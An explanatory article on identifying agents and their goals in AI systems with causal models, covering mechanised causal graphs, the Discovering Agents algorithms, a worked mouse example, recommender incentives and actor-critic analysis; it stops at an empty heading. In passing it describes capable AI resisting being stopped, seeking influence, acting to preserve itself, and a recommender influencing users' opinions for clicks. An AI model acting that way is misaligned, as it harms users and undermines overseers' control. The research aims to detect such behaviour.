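# Discovering agents and their goals in AI systems through causal models

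## What does it mean to find an agent in a causal model?

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. People, animals, companies and governments are agents in this sense, and so are some AI systems. Researchers often describe such systems with causal models, diagrams in which arrows between variables show what influences what. Finding an agent in a causal model means working out which variables are choices and which outcomes those choices are meant to bring about.

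Decision-makers are rarely labelled in real systems, unlike in economics textbooks. An AI system that learns from rewards may consist of several components, trained in separate phases with different goals, and the whole may behave in a goal-directed way even if no component looks like an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, observe that people who used causal models to analyse the safety of such systems often assumed where the agent was, and that a mistake here can spoil the analysis. They proposed a definition of an agent that experiments can check. In June 2023, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues set out a wider research programme in *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

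Finding agents matters for safety because a capable system with a harmful goal might resist being stopped, whereas an asteroid heading for Earth will not resist being pushed aside, as Everitt, Hammond and colleagues note in the opening post of the same series. Such a system may also try to gain influence over the world, since many goals are easier to reach with more of it. Developers would therefore like to know whether a given model is dangerously agentic, and whether they can build useful systems that are not agents. Everitt and colleagues add that people who want to protect human agency need to recognise when it is being lost, and that artificial agents might one day deserve moral consideration.

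### Mr Jones, his sprinkler and his grass

The series uses the example of Mr Jones, who has a lawn and a sprinkler. An arrow from the sprinkler to the grass means that intervening to switch the sprinkler on would change how likely the grass is to be green. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, the second post, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues assign probabilities to this example. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of being green if it is off, so it is green 51% of the time overall.

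An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, or changes the rule that produces it, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Switching the sprinkler on by hand raises the chance of green grass from 51% to 100%. Painting the grass green leaves the chance that the sprinkler was on at 30%, but seeing green grass raises it to about 59%, because green grass is evidence of watering. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the direction of the arrow as well as how often the two occur together. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and chance. With these equations, one can also ask whether a lawn that is green today would have been green if the sprinkler had stayed off.

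To represent Mr Jones as an agent, modellers sort the variables into three types. Rain is a chance variable, the sprinkler is a decision, and the greenness of the grass is a utility, which Mr Jones tries to maximise. The result is a causal influence diagram or, with several agents, a causal game. The agent chooses a rule, called a policy, for setting the decision variable. One optimal policy for Mr Jones is to run the sprinkler whenever it is not raining. (What he does in the rain makes no difference to the grass.) The diagram is useful for predicting what he will do, but the modeller has already assumed that he is an agent by labelling the sprinkler a decision. It is harder to infer the labels from experiments.

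For that, MacDermott and colleagues use a richer diagram called the mechanised causal graph. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed it in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) for settings with many players. The graph pairs each ordinary variable, now called an object-level variable, with a mechanism variable, which is the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism variable is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is the way grass responds to water.

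An experimenter can now intervene on the mechanisms. Suppose she replaces the lawn with a variety that stays green without watering. The sprinkler used to raise the chance of green grass from 30% to 100%, but now it has no effect. Once Mr Jones knows this, he will probably leave the sprinkler off. His policy would change because the grass's mechanism changed, so the graph needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his watering policy. This arrow runs in the opposite direction to the one from the sprinkler to the grass.

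In the causal account, this backward arrow is what it means to act for a reason. Mr Jones waters the lawn because watering makes it green, and someone can check this by changing what watering does. Ordinary physical rules show no such dependence. Air temperature falls with altitude, and Kenton and colleagues point out that this law is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. Researchers who work on causality often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way, but the assumption fails wherever an agent is present. The account concerns only how Mr Jones's policy depends on consequences, so it needs no claim about what goes on in his mind. The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* add further checks before they label anything a decision, because a single arrow between mechanisms is not enough.

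### Interventions that an agent can and cannot adapt to

Mr Jones can respond to the new grass only if he learns of it before he chooses his policy. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agent chooses a policy, and the agent knows about it. A post-policy intervention happens after that choice, and the policy stays the same even if it no longer makes sense. If a neighbour secretly replaces the turf overnight, Mr Jones keeps watering a lawn that does not need it.

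In a mechanised graph, pre-policy interventions act on mechanism variables and post-policy interventions act on object-level variables. This is why the watering policy has an incoming arrow from the grass's mechanism but not from the grass itself. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction by imagining that the same situation repeats many times. A change to a mechanism lasts through every round, so a learner has time to adjust, while a change to an object-level variable affects a single round, after learning has settled. On this reading, measuring a policy requires observing many rounds.

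An experimenter who ignores the distinction can easily miss an agent. If she changes the environment once, without warning, and sees no change in behaviour, she has learned very little, because even a perfectly rational agent would have behaved the same way.

When there are several agents, some may know of an intervention while others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm that sees only the worker's education before deciding whether to hire. Earlier work on causal games treated every intervention as visible to all the agents or to none. The paper removes that restriction and proves that four basic operations are enough to build any causal intervention: setting an object-level variable, setting a mechanism, adding a variable, and removing one.

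### The definition and its rivals

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They illustrate this with a firm and a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. However well it stops the water, it isn't an agent like the firm, because it would stay the same if someone widened the pipe. Observing one price and one blocked pipe isn't enough to tell which is the agent, since the difference lies in what each would do under other conditions.

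People pass the test easily, partly because we can easily tell them that something has changed. Finished artefacts such as thermostats and trained neural networks are harder cases, because they often cannot adapt even though the process that made them would have adapted.

The definition has a precursor in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes this to mean, roughly, that no observer-independent fact makes a system an agent, and that one can only say how well the description fits. Kenton and colleagues present their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets Dennett. Unlike the stance, their definition comes with an experiment that should give the same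 result whoever runs it. The investigators must first agree on the variables and on how to measure and set them, and much depends on that choice.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and compares how probable it is under two families of description. One family describes the system as a device, which follows a rule mapping inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent, which approximately optimises some goal. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is the agent family's likelihood divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. The paper tests this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device description made the record nearly 300 million times as probable as the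 agent description did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made the record about 940 times as probable as the device description did. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

A description that assigns high probability to a record of behaviour also compresses that record well, and Kenton and colleagues criticise the method for relying on compression. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, one bit describes its behaviour, and attributing a goal to the system could not shorten that description. They also object that the method considers only what a system does, so it may classify something that is optimal by accident, like the rock, as an agent.

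The rock is not the best example of this second complaint, because "it stays put" is a very short description of a device, and Orseau and colleagues argue that Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a supposed wish to reach the ground does. The complaint is stronger for a large, complicated table of responses that happens to suit some goal, because the goal is then the shorter description. The complaint weakens as the record of behavior grows more varied, since a system that keeps reaching the same balloon around different obstacles is showing some of the adaptation that the causal test is meant to detect. The method also needs no interventions, which is an advantage when nobody can experiment on the system.

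Alex Flint does without the system boundary that Orseau and colleagues take as given. *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a growing tree, which will sprout again after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls do not, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A program that computes the square root of two by repeated correction also qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs.

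Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint suggests asking whether a small change could redirect the system towards another target. They doubt that this would pick out the decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. Flint would accept much of this. *The ground of optimization* argues that in general nobody can say which part is doing the optimising, any more than one can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That seems right for a tree, but an engineer who must decide which component of an AI system to retrain or switch off needs to know which part is doing the optimising, and Flint's definition was not designed to identify it.

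The closest match is from Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who writes in *Saving Time* (2021) that "agency is time travel". On this view, an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past, because the consequences of an action help to bring it about. The paradox is only apparent, because the agent models the consequences before choosing, and the physical consequences come after the choice. In Mr Jones's garden, the arrow from the grass's mechanism to the watering policy runs backwards, but how grass responds to water is settled well before he touches the tap. Garrabrant's version places a model of the future inside the agent, whereas the test in *Discovering Agents* requires only that the policy would change if actions had different effects.

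### Degrees of agency and open questions

That test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott and colleagues argue that agency also comes in degrees, along eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What varies | Illustration or proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | The range of options | A thermostat controls only heater output; most people can do and say a great many things |
| Influence | How far actions change the world | A language model with millions of users has more than one that only its developers use |
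| Speed of adaptation | How soon behaviour responds to a change | A person puts on a coat; a species grows warmer fur over many generations |
| Effectiveness of adaptation | How well the system does after a change | Its performance with and without the intervention |
| Robustness | Which changes in the environment it adapts to | Interventions on the environment |
| Retargetability | Which changes of goal it adapts to | Interventions on the utility |
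| Coherence | How similar the goal is across decisions | Governments can pursue large building projects for decades; AutoGPT, a language agent of 2023, soon veered off course |
| Self-preservation | Whether the system acts to keep itself going | A satellite navigation system has no such drive, though it is somewhat goal-directed |

The paper mentions two other possible dimensions: how clearly a boundary separates the system from its environment, and how much the system perceives. It does not combine the dimensions into one score, which would seem to require arbitrary weights. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is more coherent than any human but has far fewer options.

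They do call adaptation the most important, but a more recent definition does not require it. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) defines a system as having agency over something it observes if the system's own actions measurably affect that thing. A machine that repeats one fixed routine could meet this definition, provided that the routine changes what its sensors pick up. It would still fail the causal test, because no change in the consequences would alter the routine.

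The 2023 post ends with research questions that follow from this picture. MacDermott and colleagues ask whether a single formal theory could cover all the dimensions, and whether a small independent set of them would generate the rest. They want to know how to measure goal-directedness in language models and in people, perhaps by using influence, adaptation and coherence to put an upper limit on it. They also ask whether engineers can build systems that are only partly goal-directed. Evolution probably selected for all the dimensions together, but a designer could leave out self-preservation, and might keep most of the benefits of AI with much less of the danger. The last questions are how agency arises from less agentic parts, and when a digital assistant strengthens or undermines its user's agency, as when a person plays chess with help from the program AlphaZero.

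## How does the Discovering Agents method identify decisions and goals?

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition of an agent into a procedure. An experimenter starts with a list of variables and intervenes on them to find out which respond to which. She uses the pattern of responses to work out which variables are decisions, what goals those decisions serve, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent. The smallest example in *Discovering Agents* involves a mouse and three variables.

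A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. D stands for the mouse's choice, X for where it ends up, and U for its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. D affects X, and X affects U.

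A mouse that goes right can find the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The chances of success are:

- Going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- Going left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The difference between them is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is the better choice whenever p and q are both above one half or both below it. If the experimenter sets q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if she instead makes the floor so slippery that p is 0.25. Doing both makes right the better choice again. If either p or q is 0.5, the mouse does equally well whichever way it goes.

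Each of the three variables has a mechanism, which is itself a variable, so there are six in all. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The mechanism of X is the slip rule, which sets p, and the mechanism of U is the cheese rule, which sets q.

### Drawing the graph

Algorithm 1 begins with what Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the probability distribution of the second changes. If it does under at least one setting of the other variables, she draws an arrow from the first to the second. She repeats this for every ordered pair of variables.

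The mouse's choice affects its utility only through its position. With the position fixed, changing the choice makes no difference to whether the mouse gets the cheese, so she draws no arrow from D to U. When she changes q from 0.9 to 0.1 with p fixed at 0.75, the mouse switches from right to left, so she draws an arrow from the cheese rule to the policy. If she had fixed p at 0.5, no change in q would have changed its choice, so she has to try every setting of the other variables before she can rule out an arrow.

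The finished graph has seven arrows. One runs from D to X, one runs from X to U, and three run from the mechanisms to the variables they govern. The last two run from the slip rule and the cheese rule to the policy. No arrow runs from the policy to the slip rule, because the ice is the same whatever the mouse intends to do.

Holding everything else fixed also lets the procedure handle loops. Hammond and colleagues explain that loops are common in games, where each player's best policy may depend on the other's. A change to one policy could then travel around the loop and back, but holding the rest of the loop fixed prevents this. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanisms but not among ordinary variables. Algorithm 1 also stops with an error if an ordinary variable affects a mechanism or does not have exactly one mechanism. The experimenter must specify beforehand which variables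 are mechanisms, which some critics regard as the hard part.

### Separating the goal from the means

The policy now has two incoming arrows, but the mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese. Algorithm 1 captures this difference by marking some arrows between mechanisms as terminal edges, which show that a policy responds to a variable for its own sake rather than for its downstream effects.

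Finding these edges requires a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For example, the experimenter could install a machine that carries the mouse left or right based on a coin toss, regardless of what the mouse chose. The new slip rule then satisfies Pr(X | D, new rule) = Pr(X | new rule). Because she changes the mechanism rather than the outcome of a single round, the mouse can learn about the machine and adapt to it.

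Take an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V. It is terminal if it passes two tests:

1. The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W when every variable that W directly affects ignores W.
2. The mechanism of V stops responding to the mechanism of W when every variable that V directly affects ignores V.

The first test passes if the response persists in at least one setting, which means that W matters even when it has no further effects. The second passes only if the response disappears in every setting, which means that V was adapting because of its effects.

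The arrow from the cheese rule to the policy passes both tests. U affects nothing else in the model, so the first test makes no difference, and the mouse still changes direction when q goes from 0.9 to 0.1. For the second test, the experimenter makes X independent of D, using either the coin-tossing machine or ice with p = 0.5. The mouse's choice then has no effect on where it ends up, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when q changes.

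The arrow from the slip rule to the policy fails the first test. X directly affects only U, so the experimenter makes U independent of X, for instance by setting q to 0.5. The mouse then has an even chance of cheese on either side, so changing p, which sets how slippery the floor is, no longer changes the policy. The mouse had responded to the ice only because it affected the chance of getting cheese.

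The second test excludes things that change for no purpose. For example, a wooden shelf may sag further under the same load in a damp climate than in a dry one. The shelf's rule for sagging responds to the rule for the weather, but it would do so even if nothing depended on how far the shelf sagged.

### From the graph to agents and back

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to label each variable. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All the others are chance variables. In the mouse's graph, the only terminal edge runs from the cheese rule to the policy, so the algorithm correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. A graph with no terminal edges contains no agents, and Algorithm 2 returns it as an ordinary causal graph.

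The algorithm counts agents by grouping the mechanisms that terminal edges connect, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each connected group is one agent. If the mouse had to make two choices on its way to the cheese, both policies would have terminal edges from the cheese rule, so the algorithm would assign both choices to the same agent. A second animal looking for its own food would form a separate group.

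Algorithm 3 translates in the other direction, from a game graph with decisions and utilities already labelled to the mechanised graph that the experiments should produce. For each decision, it finds the mechanisms relevant to the policy using a criterion that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed for games in 2003. To apply the criterion to a variable's mechanism, one adds an imaginary extra cause to the variable. The mechanism is relevant if learning about that cause could tell someone more about the agent's later utilities, even if they already knew the decision and everything the agent saw when making it. For the mouse, both the slip rule and the cheese rule are relevant.

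An arrow is terminal if it comes from one of the agent's utilities and there is a path from the decision to that utility which avoids the agent's other utilities. (The printed pseudocode omits the condition that the variable must be a utility, although the accompanying text includes it. Without the condition, Algorithm 3 would wrongly mark the arrow from the slip rule as terminal.)

Applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 to a game graph returns the same graph, provided it meets the assumptions described below. Starting from a mechanised graph and applying the algorithms in the opposite order may lose information, because a mechanised graph can contain more than a game graph. For example, if the cheese tends to slide on the ice, the cheese rule depends on the slip rule, but a game graph cannot show that dependence. Kenton and colleagues prove that this round trip returns the original mechanised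 graph if two conditions hold: the graph could have come from a game that meets their assumptions, and every mechanism that responds to another mechanism also has an incoming terminal edge.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

By Theorem 1, if a system is a certain kind of game, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover its true game graph and correctly identify every decision, utility and agent. The theorem requires five assumptions.

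| Assumption | In plain words | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | Paths from decisions to utilities join each agent's decisions and utilities into one group, and the groups do not overlap | Gives every decision a utility to respond to, and lets each group stand for one agent |
| Best responses | After any change to the mechanisms, every agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation it could face | Ensures that an agent switches policy when switching pays |
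| Fixed tie-breaking | An agent always picks the same one out of several equally good policies | Ensures that an agent does not switch for no reason |
| Only decisions adapt | Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal edges | Excludes false decisions |
| Full control | The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule based on its direct causes | Lets her set up the cases on which the proof depends |

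The mouse example illustrates the central step of the proof. The experimenter sets X equal to D and makes U equal 1 only on the right, so the mouse goes right. She then reverses the cheese rule and the mouse goes left, so its policy responds to the rule. Next she makes X independent of D. All policies are now equally good, and a mouse that breaks ties in a fixed way will keep the same policy wherever she puts the cheese. The edge therefore passes both tests. The same construction works for any decision. The experimenter chooses a path from the decision to one of the agent's utilities, copies the decision's value along it, and makes everything else independent of the decision.

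The proof must also show that the algorithms do not mislabel other variables as utilities. Suppose W is not a utility. When the variables downstream of W do not respond to it and the experimenter holds all other mechanisms fixed, changing W's mechanism cannot alter any agent's expected utility. No agent has a reason to respond to the change, so the algorithms never label W as a utility.

The proof rules out false decisions only by citing the assumption that nothing but decisions has incoming terminal edges. It derives nothing about how rocks, shelves or other non-agents behave. This gap is limited, because anything that passed both tests would adapt to the consequences of its behaviour and so count as an agent under the definition. But the proof offers no independent argument to someone who defines decisions differently.

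Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, because it excludes cases such as a human and a robot who share a utility, and they call the others more benign. But the assumption of best responses seems more restrictive than they suggest, because no real learner finds the best policy after every possible change to its world.

Much weaker conditions are enough if the aim is only to avoid missing a decision. The model must include a utility that the decision affects, or a variable on the causal path between them. That variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter needs interventions that change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Algorithm 2 will then find the decision, but it may also wrongly label other variables as decisions.

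These conditions are still easy to violate by accident. If the experimenter lowered q only from 0.9 to 0.7, the mouse would still have a 0.60 chance of finding the cheese by going right, so it would not change course. She might conclude that the mouse was not an agent, when her intervention had been too small.

Requiring an agent to respond to something keeps the method from treating every variable as an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that any variable can be described as a perfectly rational agent with a constant utility, since every choice is then equally good. This description is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict behaviour. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They treat utility as a function of the variables rather than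 as a variable in the graph. In Discovering Agents, a system with a constant utility and fixed tie-breaking would never respond to anything, so it would have no terminal edges and Algorithm 2 would not label it a decision.

### The conflict with independent mechanisms

Arrows between mechanisms violate a principle that much of causal machine learning relies on. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states that the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". This independence allows a model to carry over from one setting to another, as the law relating temperature to altitude does.

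Kenton and colleagues divide the principle into two claims, and the mouse is a counterexample to both. The first is that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, but moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy. The second is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another, but an observer who sees a well-informed mouse consistently going right can infer that p and q are on the same side of one half without looking at the ice or the cheese. The policy also does not carry over to new settings, so a record of a mouse that always goes right does not reliably predict what it will do after the cheese has moved.

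According to Kenton and colleagues, the principle fails for any mechanism that is an agent's policy or is strategically relevant to one. Methods can therefore safely assume independence only when no agents helped produce the data. Sociological data probably don't meet this condition, nor do data that a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards, generates during training. The assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges is a weaker replacement for the principle. It permits other links between mechanisms if they are not terminal. Kenton and colleagues hope that researchers will use Algorithm 1 to find the mechanisms that violate independence and continue to assume it for the rest.

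### The cost of the experiments

Leave-one-out discovery is simple, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of variables. With n variables there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If each variable has only two possible values, the other n − 2 variables have 2^(n−2) possible settings, and ruling out an arrow means trying them all. The six variables of the mouse model need up to 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons. Twenty variables would need up to 380 × 262,144, or about 100 million. These counts exclude the tests for terminal edges.

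The mouse's policy is the outcome in 80 of the 480 comparisons, but 32 experiments cover all 80 because the other five variables have only 32 combined settings. If the experimenter assumes that events in a single round cannot change the policy, she needs to test only the four combinations of p and q. Each experiment is slow, however, because the mouse must first settle into a new policy and she must then watch many rounds to measure it. If the mouse is a machine learning system, every new setting of the mechanisms requires another training run.

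Replying to a reader of the forum post that accompanied the paper, Kenton guessed that the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. This estimate includes the pairs of variables but not the settings of all the other variables. Kenton also suggested merging variables when there are too many, and expected this to rarely hide the presence of an agent, though it might change the number of agents.

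Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that faster methods exist under stronger assumptions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, or five experiments for 20 variables. Each experiment is much larger than a single comparison, because the experimenter randomises up to half of the variables at once and then studies the statistical relationships among all of them. The result also assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, so it could speed up the search among ordinary variables, but not among the mechanisms of agents that react to one another.

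*A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar et al., 2022) shows how many experiments are needed for graphs with loops. In the worst case, the number must be at least the size of the largest group of variables that all affect one another, directly or indirectly, and some experiments must intervene on all but one of the group's members at once. The paper's proposed procedure comes close to this minimum. It assumes that the equations always have exactly one solution, which is not true of many games because they have several equilibria.

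*Discovering Agents* proves that its algorithms are correct and works through its examples by hand, but it reports no experiment on a learned system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) later published an abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, that describes what the method can find more cautiously than the original does. It refers to discovering "the presence of agents" and adds the condition "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote in the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues that the main value of the work is conceptual clarification, and that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist. On that view, a researcher can decide how to draw a diagram by asking what the experiments would show, without running 100 million comparisons.

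## How much does the answer depend on how the system is modelled?

Asking what the experiments would show can expose gaps in diagrams researchers already use. Kenton and colleagues apply this check to an online content recommender and to a common design for learning from rewards. In both cases, a reasonable diagram had led, or could lead, to a conclusion about safety that depended on something the diagram left out.

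### A recommender that looked safe

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) considers an AI system that chooses posts to show a user and aims for clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. The paper defines an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if it can affect its utility by using its decision to influence that variable. In a diagram with one decision, the incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. Posts change opinions and opinions change clicks, so a system that aims for real clicks may have an incentive to change opinions.

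The paper proposes changing the recommender's utility to the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, the posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the recommender then had no incentive to influence the user's opinions.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Developers usually fit a model that predicts clicks to records of past users, whose opinions the posts may have changed before they clicked. In an invented example, users click on 50% of apolitical posts and would click on 40% of political posts if their opinions stayed the same. But political posts make users more partisan, which raises the rate for those posts to 60%. A model fitted to past clicks predicts 60% for political posts, so the recommender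 shows them. If users became immune to this influence, a model fitted to their new clicks would predict 40%, and the recommender would switch to apolitical posts.

The mechanised graph shows this dependence as a directed path from the rule by which users change their opinions, through the rule that produces predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how users respond to influence, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as a sign that the system influences users in a goal-directed way. The earlier game graph had no mechanism variables, so it could not show this path.

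The claim of safety is easier to defend if the predictions come from a different procedure. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Political beliefs may be an example. They train the agent on a path-specific objective, which scores each action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under some default action. If the default is an apolitical post that leaves opinions alone, political posts score 40% in the example above. The recommender then shows apolitical posts, however strongly political ones would sway the user. (It might still respond to a change in how opinions develop under the default, so an experimenter would have to test the two kinds of change separately.)

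Under this objective, an agent with no incentive to change opinions may still change them systematically as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, but they say nobody yet knows how to prove stability. They also show that experiments alone cannot generally identify the effects the objective depends on when those effects extend beyond a single time step.

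The same game graph fits both recommenders, so we can't tell from the graph whether the design is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis based on such graphs can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a policy has an incoming arrow. The 2021 theorem still holds for systems that meet this condition. But developers commonly fit a system's score to data about the people it affects, and the condition is then likely to fail.

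### Two agents or one?

Actor-critic learning is a standard way to train a system from rewards. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a single-step version, in which the action affects the state of the world and the state determines the reward. The actor's utility is Y, the reward that the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

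Suppose a good state brings a reward 80% of the time and a bad state 20% of the time. Action *a* leads to the good state with probability 0.25 and action *b* with probability 0.75. An accurate critic gives *a* a score of 0.35 and *b* a score of 0.65, so the actor chooses *b*. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic swaps its scores and the actor switches to *a*. But if she also holds the critic's scores at their old values, the actor keeps choosing *b*, even though *b* now brings less reward on average than *a*.

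The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy, but none to the actor's policy. Terminal edges link the actor's policy to the critic's score and the critic's policy to its prediction error. These edges form two separate groups, so the algorithms find two agents. The actor pursues a high score and the critic pursues accurate predictions, whether the reward is low or high, so neither maximises reward.

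The system as a whole still selects actions that bring reward. In a 2019 private communication that Kenton and colleagues report, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this to question incentive analysis. A modeller could reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. In that diagram, no path runs from the critic's scores through the state or the reward to the critic's utility. The analysis would then imply that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward, which is wrong in any practical sense.

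The algorithms label the actor's choice a decision, which rules out Christiano's diagram. This only partly answers the objection, because the 2021 test for incentives covers only diagrams with one agent, and the correct diagram has two. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new concept for the influence that the actor and critic exert together. They also offer a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic. Its single agent takes an action that affects the state, and the state affects the reward, which is the agent's utility. The 2021 test finds the expected incentive to influence the state when applied to this diagram.

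### When the coarser graph is valid

Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for why the coarser diagram was accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues supply one using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model, without overlaps, and gives rules for translating values and interventions. The abstraction is valid if intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. This must hold for every intervention that the rules cover, and also when nobody intervenes. A valid abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model.

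For the actor-critic system, the translation keeps the action, the state and the reward unchanged and drops everything else. Whatever effects the actions have, an accurate critic outputs each action's expected reward, and the actor picks the action with the highest. A single reward-maximising agent would make the same choices, *b* in the example and *a* after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent diagram is a strong abstraction of the two-agent one, and that its agent always responds in the way that maximises reward.

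Both diagrams are therefore correct, but they are suited to different questions. The translation does not cover interventions on the critic. Someone who tampered with the critic's scores could make the actor choose a worse action, which the one-agent diagram would not predict. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, which a critic still in training does not do.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, grouping together parts that never adapt does not produce a whole that adapts. Suppose a variable in the simple model corresponds to detailed variables whose mechanisms never respond to any other mechanism. If the abstraction is strong and the translation loses no information about the variable's direct causes, then the variable cannot be a non-trivial agent.

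The condition about lost information is necessary. For example, a turnstile that admits adults and refuses children follows one fixed rule, but if a model records only that a person has arrived, the turnstile's admission rate will appear to respond to changes in the crowd. The result also doesn't cover groups whose members do adapt. Those groups worry safety researchers most, because several AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has alone.

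Jørgensen and colleagues measure how well treating such a group as a single agent predicts its behaviour. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The interventions lower a, the citizen's appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, the outcome is an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, and a neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the country's. They train the network on 1,000 interventions, test it on 500 others, and compare it with a baseline that always predicts the outcome that would occur without any intervention.

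| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Payments reward honest reports, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

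The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The error for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting is mainly a check on the method, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility and the abstraction is known to be exact. The error for median voting is more informative, because a country behaved very nearly like one agent under this rule even though no formula guaranteed that it would.

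The result for random dictators is poor, but much of the error comes from not knowing who is in charge, since each draw may select someone with different preferences. A country with a known, permanent dictator would have exactly the right form to be an agent. The experiment is intended as a proof of concept, and it assumes that citizens are rational.

### Agents that the algorithms merge or miss

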